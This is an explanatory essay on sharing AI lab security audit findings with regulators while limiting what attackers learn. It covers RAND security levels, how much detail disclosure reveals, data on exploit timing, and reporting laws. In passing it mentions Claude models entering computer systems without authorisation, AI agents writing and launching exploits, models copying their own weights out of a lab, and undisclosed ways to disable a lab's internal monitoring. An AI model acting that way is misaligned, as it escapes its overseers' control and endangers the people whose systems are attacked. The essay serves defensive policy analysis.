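# Sharing AI Lab Security Audit Findings with Regulators Without Helping Attackers

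## What does a security audit of an AI lab contain, and who wants to see it?

A security audit is a structured review of how well an organisation protects its systems, done by its own staff or by outsiders. At an AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, the most valuable thing to protect is usually the model itself, so much of the audit examines whether someone could steal a copy. Many companies also commission a penetration test, in which testers try to break in with the company's permission and report what worked. Either document amounts to a list of ways into the lab. Regulators need some of this information to judge whether the lab is secure, and the public needs some of it to judge the regulators, but each extra copy is another that a spy could steal.

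On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably keep out skilled government hackers. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how both labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

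Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force because an outside assessor can examine internet-facing systems and read what the company publishes, but cannot check whether an internal rule, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the model, applies on every server.

It has less force against this conclusion, because Anthropic had already said something close to it. In August 2026 the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), a review of the dangers its own models pose. According to Faisal, the report described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for Anthropic's current safeguards. These were sophisticated insiders and states that combine new "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic wrote that no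 frontier developer, itself included, meets that bar, though it was investing heavily to get there. A security blogger's commentary, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the safeguards do cover cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. That is roughly level 3, or perhaps slightly less, since level 3 also covers insider threats, as the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes, and Anthropic excludes the sophisticated ones.

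The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Faisal cites no comparable admission from the company. But in September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model. The three had far fewer resources than an intelligence service, though breaking into a company's systems is not the same as stealing its model.

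### What a thief would take

The target is the model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how an AI model handles data and produces answers. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The Israeli news site ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), points out that a thief could do so without some of the developer's safety mechanisms and without any developer oversight. A thief would also get much of the value of a leading model without the vast computing facilities, specialist staff and billions of dollars needed to train it, as Georgakopoulos (2026) explains in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*.

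A government that steals AI can use it for military and intelligence purposes as well as to save money. In a position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic quotes Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance. Anthropic has an interest in making this point because it competes with Chinese developers, but both it and OpenAI have been spending money to hire from US intelligence to counter state espionage, which suggests that they believe it (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The chief executive of Strider, quoted in the same article, says that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

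A lab's unpublished research is worth stealing too. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten existing encryption. According to ynet, US authorities added that the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. A state that stole such a discovery could in theory read encrypted messages it has stored for years.

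Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to guard, and the commentary on its August report gives three reasons. The company keeps adding computing sites from suppliers whose security varies, and each site gives attackers another target. AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences mature. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic blocks other ways to get at a model's abilities, for instance with stricter identity checks on customers.

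### The five RAND levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out the scale. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a lab can probably stop. The report gives a rough size for each attack to make the categories concrete.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
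| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
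| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The attacker considered at SL4 has only ten times the budget of the one at SL3, but is a state. A state can intercept communications, recruit an employee or send someone into the building, and its hackers need not fear arrest at home. The scale therefore covers physical theft as well as hacking.

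Reaching the upper levels is expensive, and the measures required could also slow the development of new models. Rosen's list of what the labs would have to do, reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access.

A security level doesn't show what a lab should repair. Two labs at SL3 may have quite different weaknesses, and someone has to read the report to learn what they are.

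### What is in the report

Formats differ from one firm to the next, but most penetration-test reports, and many audits, follow much the same order.

Audit reports begin with the scope: which systems, offices and people the testers could examine, over what period, and what was off limits. Defining the scope serves a legal purpose, since breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. It also helps readers judge how far to trust a clean result. Two of Anthropic's incidents in 2026 began outside its own network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three cases of Claude models entering real computer systems without authorisation to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment. Separately, in April, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access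 to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors did not reach the weights. An audit limited to Anthropic's own systems would probably have missed both problems.

The method section comes next and explains what the testers knew at the start, which tools they used and how long they spent. A tester with a staff account and the source code will find things that a stranger on the internet will not. Anthropic's complaint about RAND concerns method in this sense. By contrast, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic. The commentary on the August report says the attempt found several new vulnerabilities,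 some of which Anthropic has since patched. Finding nothing after three weeks of work from close up would have been much stronger evidence of security than finding nothing after a day of scanning from outside.

A penetration-test report then describes the attack step by step to show how minor weaknesses combine. Suppose a tester guesses the password of an old test account, finds a key to the backup system in its files, and discovers that the backup system can read the storage where the lab keeps its weights. An engineer might have put off fixing any one of these faults for months, but together they allow an attacker to reach the model from the internet.

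The findings take up most of the report. Each finding describes one weakness, its location, its severity and the evidence for it. Many testers rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easy the weakness is to exploit and how much damage would follow. Managers use the scores to prioritize repairs. The evidence might be a screenshot, a log extract or the exact commands the tester typed. Engineers use it to reproduce the fault, confirm that it is real and later check that it has been fixed. Reproducing the fault also settles arguments with teams that deny having a problem.

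The last part of the audit recommends what to change, who should change it and by when. If the testers come back to check the repairs, they also record which ones worked. Readers can use this part to see whether the lab acts on what it learns and which vulnerabilities are still open.

### Who reads it, and what they have to decide

The lab's engineers decide what to repair and how, so they need the whole audit, down to the commands. The board decides how much to spend and whether a weakness is bad enough to hold back a new model. A board facing the costs that Rosen describes needs to know whether the fault could let an attacker reach the weights, how long the repair will take and what it will delay, but has little use for the name of the faulty server.

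A regulator has to decide whether the lab is meeting its legal duties and whether to order a change. Severity scores alone are a weak basis for these decisions. They are judgements, often made by a firm that wants to keep the lab as a client, and a regulator who cannot see any of the evidence has to take them on trust. Legislators have to decide whether the law itself demands enough. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". To test that view, a legislator would want to know whether the same failings recur across labs and whether the labs fix them without being forced to, and would learn little more from the details of one fault.

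Customers decide whether to trust the lab with their data and whether to build products on its models. The public's decisions are the least direct, but they still matter. People decide whether the companies and the officials who supervise them deserve their confidence, and whom to vote for if they don't.

These needs differ enough that one document cannot serve them all. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors produce several versions. The lab would receive the full report, with the technical detail of every finding. Government would receive a copy with only the most sensitive passages removed. Outsiders would receive a more heavily redacted copy or a summary. Legislators are hard to place in this scheme because they belong to the government but do much of their work in public.

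Part of the arrangement already exists. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot version of its risk report, it removed some passages from the public text but showed them to its internal reviewers, its wider technical staff and METR. It also asked the internal reviewers and METR whether the redactions were appropriate, though this check has limits. The proposal mainly adds the middle copy, the one for government.

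Anthropic's August 2026 report gives an idea of what readers of the public version miss. According to the commentary, Anthropic acknowledges in the public text that there are simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version. It wanted to keep the descriptions out of search engines and future models' training data. The appendix on weight security lists ten protective measures. One limits how fast data can leave the network, which helps because a large model's weight files are enormous. Another requires two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to at least six of the ten measures, but redacted the caveats and did not indicate which measures they concern.

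The caveats are probably the most useful lines in the appendix. Suppose one names a data centre where the limit on outgoing data does not yet apply. A regulator would learn that the measure is weaker than it looks and could ask when the lab will close the gap, but a thief would learn which data centre to attack. The same problem arises throughout an audit, because the detail that proves a weakness can also show how to exploit it, though some details are far more dangerous than others.

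## Which details of a finding help an attacker, and for how long?

How much a detail helps a thief depends on what the thief could have found out without it. Most findings stop being useful to a thief once the lab has fixed the problem.

### One finding at five levels of detail

Suppose a lab has a backup server called Heron that still accepts its manufacturer's default password. The auditors could describe the problem at five levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

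| Level | What the reader sees | What an attacker gains | What a regulator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A weakness exists | "One weakness remains open." | Almost nothing, since every large company has some | A reason to ask for more |
| 2. Its type | "A device still has its factory password." | Something cheap to try on every device within reach | A question for the lab: why did nobody check for this? |
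| 3. Its severity | "9.1 out of 10." | A reason to spend time on this lab | A sense of how urgent the repair is |
| 4. The system affected | "The device is Heron, a server at the second office that holds copies of the model weights." | The target, and what it is worth | A way to judge whether the score is right |
| 5. The steps to reproduce it | "Join the guest Wi-Fi, open Heron's login page and enter the password printed in the manual." | A working attack that needs no skill | Proof, and a way to test the repair |

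Every level gives the regulator something useful, but most of the attacker's gain comes at a single level. For Heron that is level 4, because anyone who knows which device has a factory password can look the password up, and the steps save only a few minutes. For a subtle programming error it is level 5, because an attacker who knows the system and the type of flaw might still need weeks to build an attack.

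The auditors can also separate two facts in level 4. A regulator needs to know that the server holds copies of the weights, because that determines how bad the problem is, but rarely needs the server's name or office location, which are what the attacker most wants.

AI tools have made the lower levels riskier. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw in open-source software "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before a public fix existed. Anyone can download open-source code and search it at leisure, so even a hint about a flaw can help an attacker a lot. Attackers can't download a lab's private systems and would have to probe them over the network, where the lab might notice. But labs use open-source software too, and a finding that names an open-source component helps an attacker more than it would have a few years ago.

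### Two rules about secrecy

Security specialists have inherited two rules that appear to contradict each other. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put this more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Soldiers and spies have mostly believed that disclosure helps the enemy. Military bases don't publish maps of their booby traps, and a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships".

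Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy knows how their system works, but they don't have to publish everything about it. A lab that follows the principle can safely announce that two people must approve any access to the weights, because a thief who knows the rule still has to get past both of them. An audit, however, records where the lab falls short of its design. If one data centre lets a single person approve access, the lab's security there depends partly on attackers not knowing. Heron's password must stay secret even under Kerckhoffs's principle, because it is a key.

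### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when each rule applies. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. A disclosure helps attackers by revealing something they would otherwise have missed, and helps defenders by teaching them to fix the problem or alerting more of them to it.

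| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, disclosure improves security because outsiders read the code, find mistakes and help fix them. In the military case, the people who can improve the defence already know about the weakness, so publishing it informs only the enemy. Information sharing is harder to judge because disclosure helps both sides considerably. Banks that warn one another about a new fraud, for instance, want the warning to reach every bank but no fraudsters. Disclosing facts already in the public domain, such as a street map, makes little difference to either side.

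Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why secrecy often protects computers less well than military bases. The pit catches the first trespasser, but after that everyone walks around it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the model, Swire (2001) identifies three variables: how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell one another. Secrecy works best when all three are low, because every attack then resembles a first attack. Hackers can usually probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and post the results online, so its weaknesses rarely stay secret.

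Hidden surveillance is an exception. A trespasser who falls into a pit learns where it is, but a hundred trespassers can walk past a concealed camera without noticing it. Swire therefore concludes that defenders should keep their detection methods confidential even if they disclose everything else.

An AI lab that faces a patient state attacker does not fit neatly into any of the four cases, because the number of attempts the attacker gets depends on the route. A foreign intelligence service can test a lab's public website every day, but it may get only one chance to send someone past the guards at a data centre or to recruit a particular engineer. Details about guards and staff therefore deserve more protection than the brand of the firewall.

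A state can also learn a lot from a single successful intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In espionage cases, the median time between break-in and discovery was 122 days, and intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. An attacker with four months inside a network can learn much of what an audit would have revealed. But even this attacker may not know what the lab's monitoring misses, and will move slowly to avoid detection. A finding that describes a gap in monitoring removes that reason for caution. This supports Anthropic's decision to omit ways of disabling its internal monitoring from its public risk report.

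States share less about the weaknesses they find than criminals do. A spy agency that finds a way into a lab has good reason to keep it from rival agencies, so other countries may not know about a weakness that one country has already found. A leaked audit could reveal it to all of them at once.

Only the lab can change Heron's password, and it has already read the audit, so publishing the server's name would not help anyone else defend their systems. A lab is therefore close to the military case for the system affected and the steps to reproduce. But knowing the type of weakness could help other labs, because they could check their own backup servers for factory passwords. That is a reason to share types of weakness among labs, and perhaps to publish them after the repair.

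The model also has weaknesses. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack thought that Swire underestimated how hard it is to judge what attackers learn, and Swire agreed that it was often hard. A defender who underestimates what attackers learn will leave a weakness open for weeks, believing that nobody could work it out sooner. Dave Aitel, who ran a company that looked for software flaws, criticized Swire more harshly in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), arguing that he had confused two meanings of "attack". Researchers find most flaws by studying a program on their own machines, where they can run it as often as they like, and only then attack a real target. Swire replied that some software runs only on other people's systems.

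Secrecy protects some parts of a lab better than others. It does little to protect a commercial firewall, because an attacker can buy the same one and take it apart. The lab's own software for handling weights exists only inside the lab, so it is harder to probe. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* relays Swire's point that secrecy makes more sense in such cases.

AI agents could push all three variables up, since they can try many different attacks and learn from each failure. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models such attackers mathematically and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential growth in attacks. This is encouraging, but it also shows why a complete audit is so valuable to a thief. Layered defences protect a lab only while the attacker has to find a way through each layer, and an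 audit may describe the ways through all of them.

### Flaws that last days and flaws that last years

The lab can change Heron's password in an afternoon, but other weaknesses are part of how the lab works. Suppose 400 researchers can copy the weights because the tools they use every day depend on that access. To fix this, the lab has to rebuild the tools, decide who needs access, and persuade people to accept slower work. That could take two years, and during that time a foreign intelligence service could try to bribe or threaten any of the 400.

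A simple formula helps to compare the two:

**Added expected loss = added daily chance of a successful attack × days until repair × loss if the attack succeeds**

The formula counts only the risk that disclosure adds to what the lab would have faced anyway. The numbers below are invented.

| | Factory password on Heron | Too many staff with access |
|---|---|---|
| Added daily chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
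| Days until repair | 5 | 730 |
| Loss if the weights are stolen | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **Added expected loss** | **$5 million** | **$14.6 million** |

Disclosing the password is fifty times as dangerous on any given day, but disclosing the access problem creates nearly three times as much risk over the whole period. A severity score would probably rank the password higher, because it measures how bad a weakness is at one moment.

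Multiplying the daily chance of theft by the number of days gives a close estimate while the result is small. At 1 in 1,000 a day for two years, it gives 73%, but the correct figure is about 52%, because multiplying counts repeat thefts more than once.

Delaying the report helps only with the short-lived flaw. If the lab sends it a week later, Heron will have a new password, and the added loss from that finding will fall almost to zero. The same delay barely changes the risk from the access problem. If someone stole a copy from a regulator's files a year later, many of the findings would be out of date, and the ones an attacker could still use would be the structural weaknesses. Regulators also most need to track these weaknesses, because tracking them shows whether the lab is keeping its promises.

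The formula can understate the danger of a flaw that is fixed quickly, because an attacker who gets in before the fix may still be there afterward. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM malware routinely survives reboots and standard cleanup. Old findings can also reveal a lab's habits. If three audits in a row found factory passwords on new servers, an attacker would try the newest server first, even though the lab had fixed every reported case.

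A regulator also cannot assume that repairs will be quick. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations are taking longer to patch software flaws that attackers already exploit. Tenable has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for managing such flaws, but Verizon's annual survey of data breaches, which Tenable is discussing, shows the same trend.

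### How quickly attackers use what they learn

The best evidence on how quickly attackers respond to disclosure comes from flaws in widely used software, because researchers can compare publication dates with attack dates. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examined how disclosure affects both attackers and the companies that write the patches. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that, on average, flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or flaws that were public but unpatched. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, but when the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks.

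The jump probably happened because a patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker compares the program before and after the patch, then attacks customers who haven't installed it. A lab that changes Heron's password doesn't send anyone a patch, so the repair doesn't reveal the flaw.

In 2015, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but the total number of attacks hardly changed. In a post for the LSE, the study's team explain that attacks also ended sooner, which suggests that defenders reacted faster. The finding favours openness for mass-market software, where thousands of companies can respond to a warning. It is less reassuring for a lab, because those defenders were other users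 of the same software, and a weakness specific to one lab has no other defenders. A thief also needs to copy the weights only once, so an early theft does lasting harm even if later attacks fail.

CrowdStrike, a security company, found that when someone had published proof-of-concept code, a short program that demonstrates the attack, attackers exploited 91% of flaws within 48 hours. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, gives the fastest case as 35 minutes. Such code is the software equivalent of level 5. Researchers probably tend to write it for flaws that attackers would have wanted anyway, so it may not explain all of that speed. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that Rapid7, another security company, counted all exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 and found that 71% began within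 a week of disclosure.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports slower exploitation, with a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first known attack, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck counts every flaw it newly listed as exploited in those six months, however old, which lengthens the median. By contrast, Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, because attackers so often used flaws before a patch existed. These companies count different things, so no single number can represent the time to exploitation.

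AI is part of the reason for the speed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026) reports that in November Google described an AI system that studies security patches and turns them into attacks. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that the system could write and launch these attacks without human input.

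On 31 August 2026, a single person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that many schools use. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a venture capital firm's newsletter, describes the attack using data collected by the security company GreyNoise. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote attacks for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting. They eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model with openly available weights, so an attacker does not need a leading lab's product to work at this speed.

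Still, AI has not yet caused a surge in attacks. VulnCheck found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for software flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had become entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks on just one. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* thinks leading AI models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

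None of these figures measures what happens after somebody leaks one company's audit. A weakness at one lab may interest a handful of states rather than the thousands of criminals drawn to a flaw in popular software, but those states have more skill and patience and can use the same tools. When an audit names an unpatched commercial product, it seems prudent to assume that an attacker who reads the finding could act within days, or within hours if it includes the steps for exploiting the flaw. Nobody seems to have good data on how quickly attackers could exploit weaknesses specific to the lab.

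### How harmless facts add up

Carefully redacting each document may not be enough, because an attacker can combine several. Security officials call this the mosaic problem. Suppose a lab has twelve data centres, and its public summary states that one of them does not yet limit how fast data can leave the network, without saying which. The lab then advertises for engineers to finish network security work at "a site we took over this spring", and news reports show that it took over three sites then. A supplier later announces that it has installed the limiting equipment at two of the three. The attacker now knows which site lacks the limit, although no document named it and each author could reasonably have thought their own text harmless.

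*Protecting Sensitive Information* discusses the same difficulty in counterterrorism, where much of the information that would help a terrorist, such as press descriptions of a target's weaknesses or imagined accounts of an attack, is not officially secret. Swire noticed in 2004 that search engines were increasing the number of facts anyone could find. An AI agent can now also read thousands of job advertisements, planning applications and conference talks and look for connections between them.

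Attackers can also piece together information by comparing successive reports. If a lab lists nine of its ten protective measures as complete one year and all ten the next, a reader learns roughly when the lab closed the last gap. If the count stays at nine for three years, the reader learns that the gap is hard to close.

The person redacting a report cannot fully predict which details an attacker could combine with other information, since some of that information may not exist yet. They can at least search for what is already public before approving a passage. The mosaic argument, that harmless details can become harmful in combination, is easy to abuse because almost any fact could be part of some larger picture. An official or company can always use it to hide something embarrassing. It is fair to ask them which other facts would complete the picture and what an attacker could then do.

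### The case that secrecy protects little

Some security specialists think this caution is misplaced, because capable attackers already know most of what an audit would reveal. Swire partly agreed in his 2001 draft, where he advised anyone facing a determined and competent enemy to assume that the enemy knows about every known flaw. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which extends the debate to AI research, cites work by Shapiro and Siegel in which the effect of disclosure depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

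How much attackers already know is hard to establish. Programmers told Swire that finding new flaws takes hard work and expertise. This counts against the view that somebody has always found a flaw before it is published, which Swire compared to the theory that share prices already reflect all available information. Aitel replied that the work could not be that hard, because most people who did it earned between a petrol-station attendant's wage and a first-year lawyer's. Shostack pointed out that attackers also trade information in an underground market, and that outsiders don't know how well it works.

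If attackers generally knew about flaws before publication, many attacks should come before it. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the first known attack came by the day of publication in about 23% of cases and later in the other 77%. This suggests that publication often tells attackers something useful. But careful spy agencies try not to leave evidence, so their early attacks would be missing from the count.

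The argument that attackers already know the details of a finding is strongest for systems they can see from outside or buy, such as internet-facing servers and commercial software. It is much weaker for the list of people who can access the model weights or for what the lab's monitoring misses.

Critics of secrecy also argue that it delays repair. Suppose a structural weakness carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of theft each day while it stays secret, and the lab would take 730 days to fix it. The total chance of theft is about 1.5%. If publicity halves the repair time, the lab is no worse off even if the daily chance doubles. If publicity shortens the repair only to 600 days, secrecy is better once the daily chance rises by more than about 22%. If attackers already knew about the weakness, any faster repair lowers the total chance of theft.

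Private warnings have sometimes achieved nothing. Schneier cites researchers who told the safe maker Brinks about flaws in one of its computerised safes and said that, more than a year later, it appeared to have fixed none of them. The broader evidence is less clear. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, re-examined figures that Arora and three colleagues collected on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that the raw data did not support the popular belief that publicity makes companies patch faster. The comparison between publicised and privately reported flaws may not be fair, since researchers might report the most serious flaws privately and companies might fix those first.

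Publicity is only one way to press a lab to fix weaknesses. A regulator that can set a deadline and impose a fine could apply that pressure privately if it knows which weaknesses are still open and how long they have been there.

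## What must AI developers report to regulators, and how is it protected?

California and New York require AI developers to report some incidents after they happen, but neither state requires them to disclose weaknesses that a thief might use next, or to have an audit that lists them. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code agree to give regulators outside reviews of their security. A bill before the US Congress would go further by requiring an audit every year and a full copy for the Commerce Department.

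### California

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law's reporting rules as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.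 Someone who stole such a report would usually learn little, since the developer doesn't have to name a server or explain how the intruder got in.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident limits reporting more than its deadline does. Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a lab's best model without triggering a report if nobody was hurt, and the state might learn of the theft only after someone had used the model to do harm. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

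Large developers must also send the office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries mainly cover what a model might do inside the company, but they could easily include a gap in monitoring, which is among the details most worth hiding from attackers.

The office must limit access to reports about internal use to staff with a "specific need to know" and protect them from intruders. The section does not state these requirements for other incident reports. All of these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

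The office and the state attorney general can still pass incident reports and reports from whistleblowers to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they may send a report despite those risks. The section sets no rules for how the recipient must store it. California's records exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, so FOIA would apply to that agency's copy.

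SB 53 separately requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it protects unreleased weights. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the removed text for five years. But it doesn't have to send that text to the state, so California officials start with the same redacted framework as the public. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

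### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, which they can redact on similar grounds, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Because the amended act largely borrows California's definitions, developers probably wouldn't have to report a quiet theft of weights under it either.

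The main differences are that developers have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and that a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The department has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017, so it has more practice than California's emergency planners at handling companies' security secrets.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in laws and bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and in rules abroad. They mainly agree on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which set out what a lab intends to do. There is much less agreement about who should see audit findings, which record where a lab has fallen short.

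### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

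Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The same deadline applies if a model copies its own weights out of the lab. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

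The code also covers weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes, among other things, how it secures the model. The office receives the report unredacted, except for anything that national security law forbids the company to share. So if the US government classified part of an American lab's defences, European regulators might never see that part. The report should also include any available reviews by outside security specialists, to the extent that confidentiality agreements permit. That condition weakens the duty considerably, because penetration testers normally sign such an agreement with the lab, and a lab that wanted to keep a bad result from the office could write the agreement to forbid sharing it.

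The public gets much less information than regulators do. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out anything that would undermine their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the integrity of inspections and audits. They may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers. They must protect that data with effective cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under agreements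 that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

California's reporting rules neither limit what officials may ask for nor require them to delete what they receive. Deletion matters most for structural weaknesses, which stay useful to a thief for years. Even under a duty to delete, the authority holding the file decides when it no longer needs it, and an official who expects a lawsuit or a follow-up inspection can always find a reason to keep it.

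### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with four other sponsors, and shows that it was referred to committee on 23 July. The bill followed the two members' broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws.

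The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require two kinds of outside review. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need an annual audit. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also need continuous assessment by a private firm licensed by the under secretary. The bill calls these firms independent verification organisations.

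Heron, the imaginary backup server that still has its factory password, shows how an annual audit would travel.

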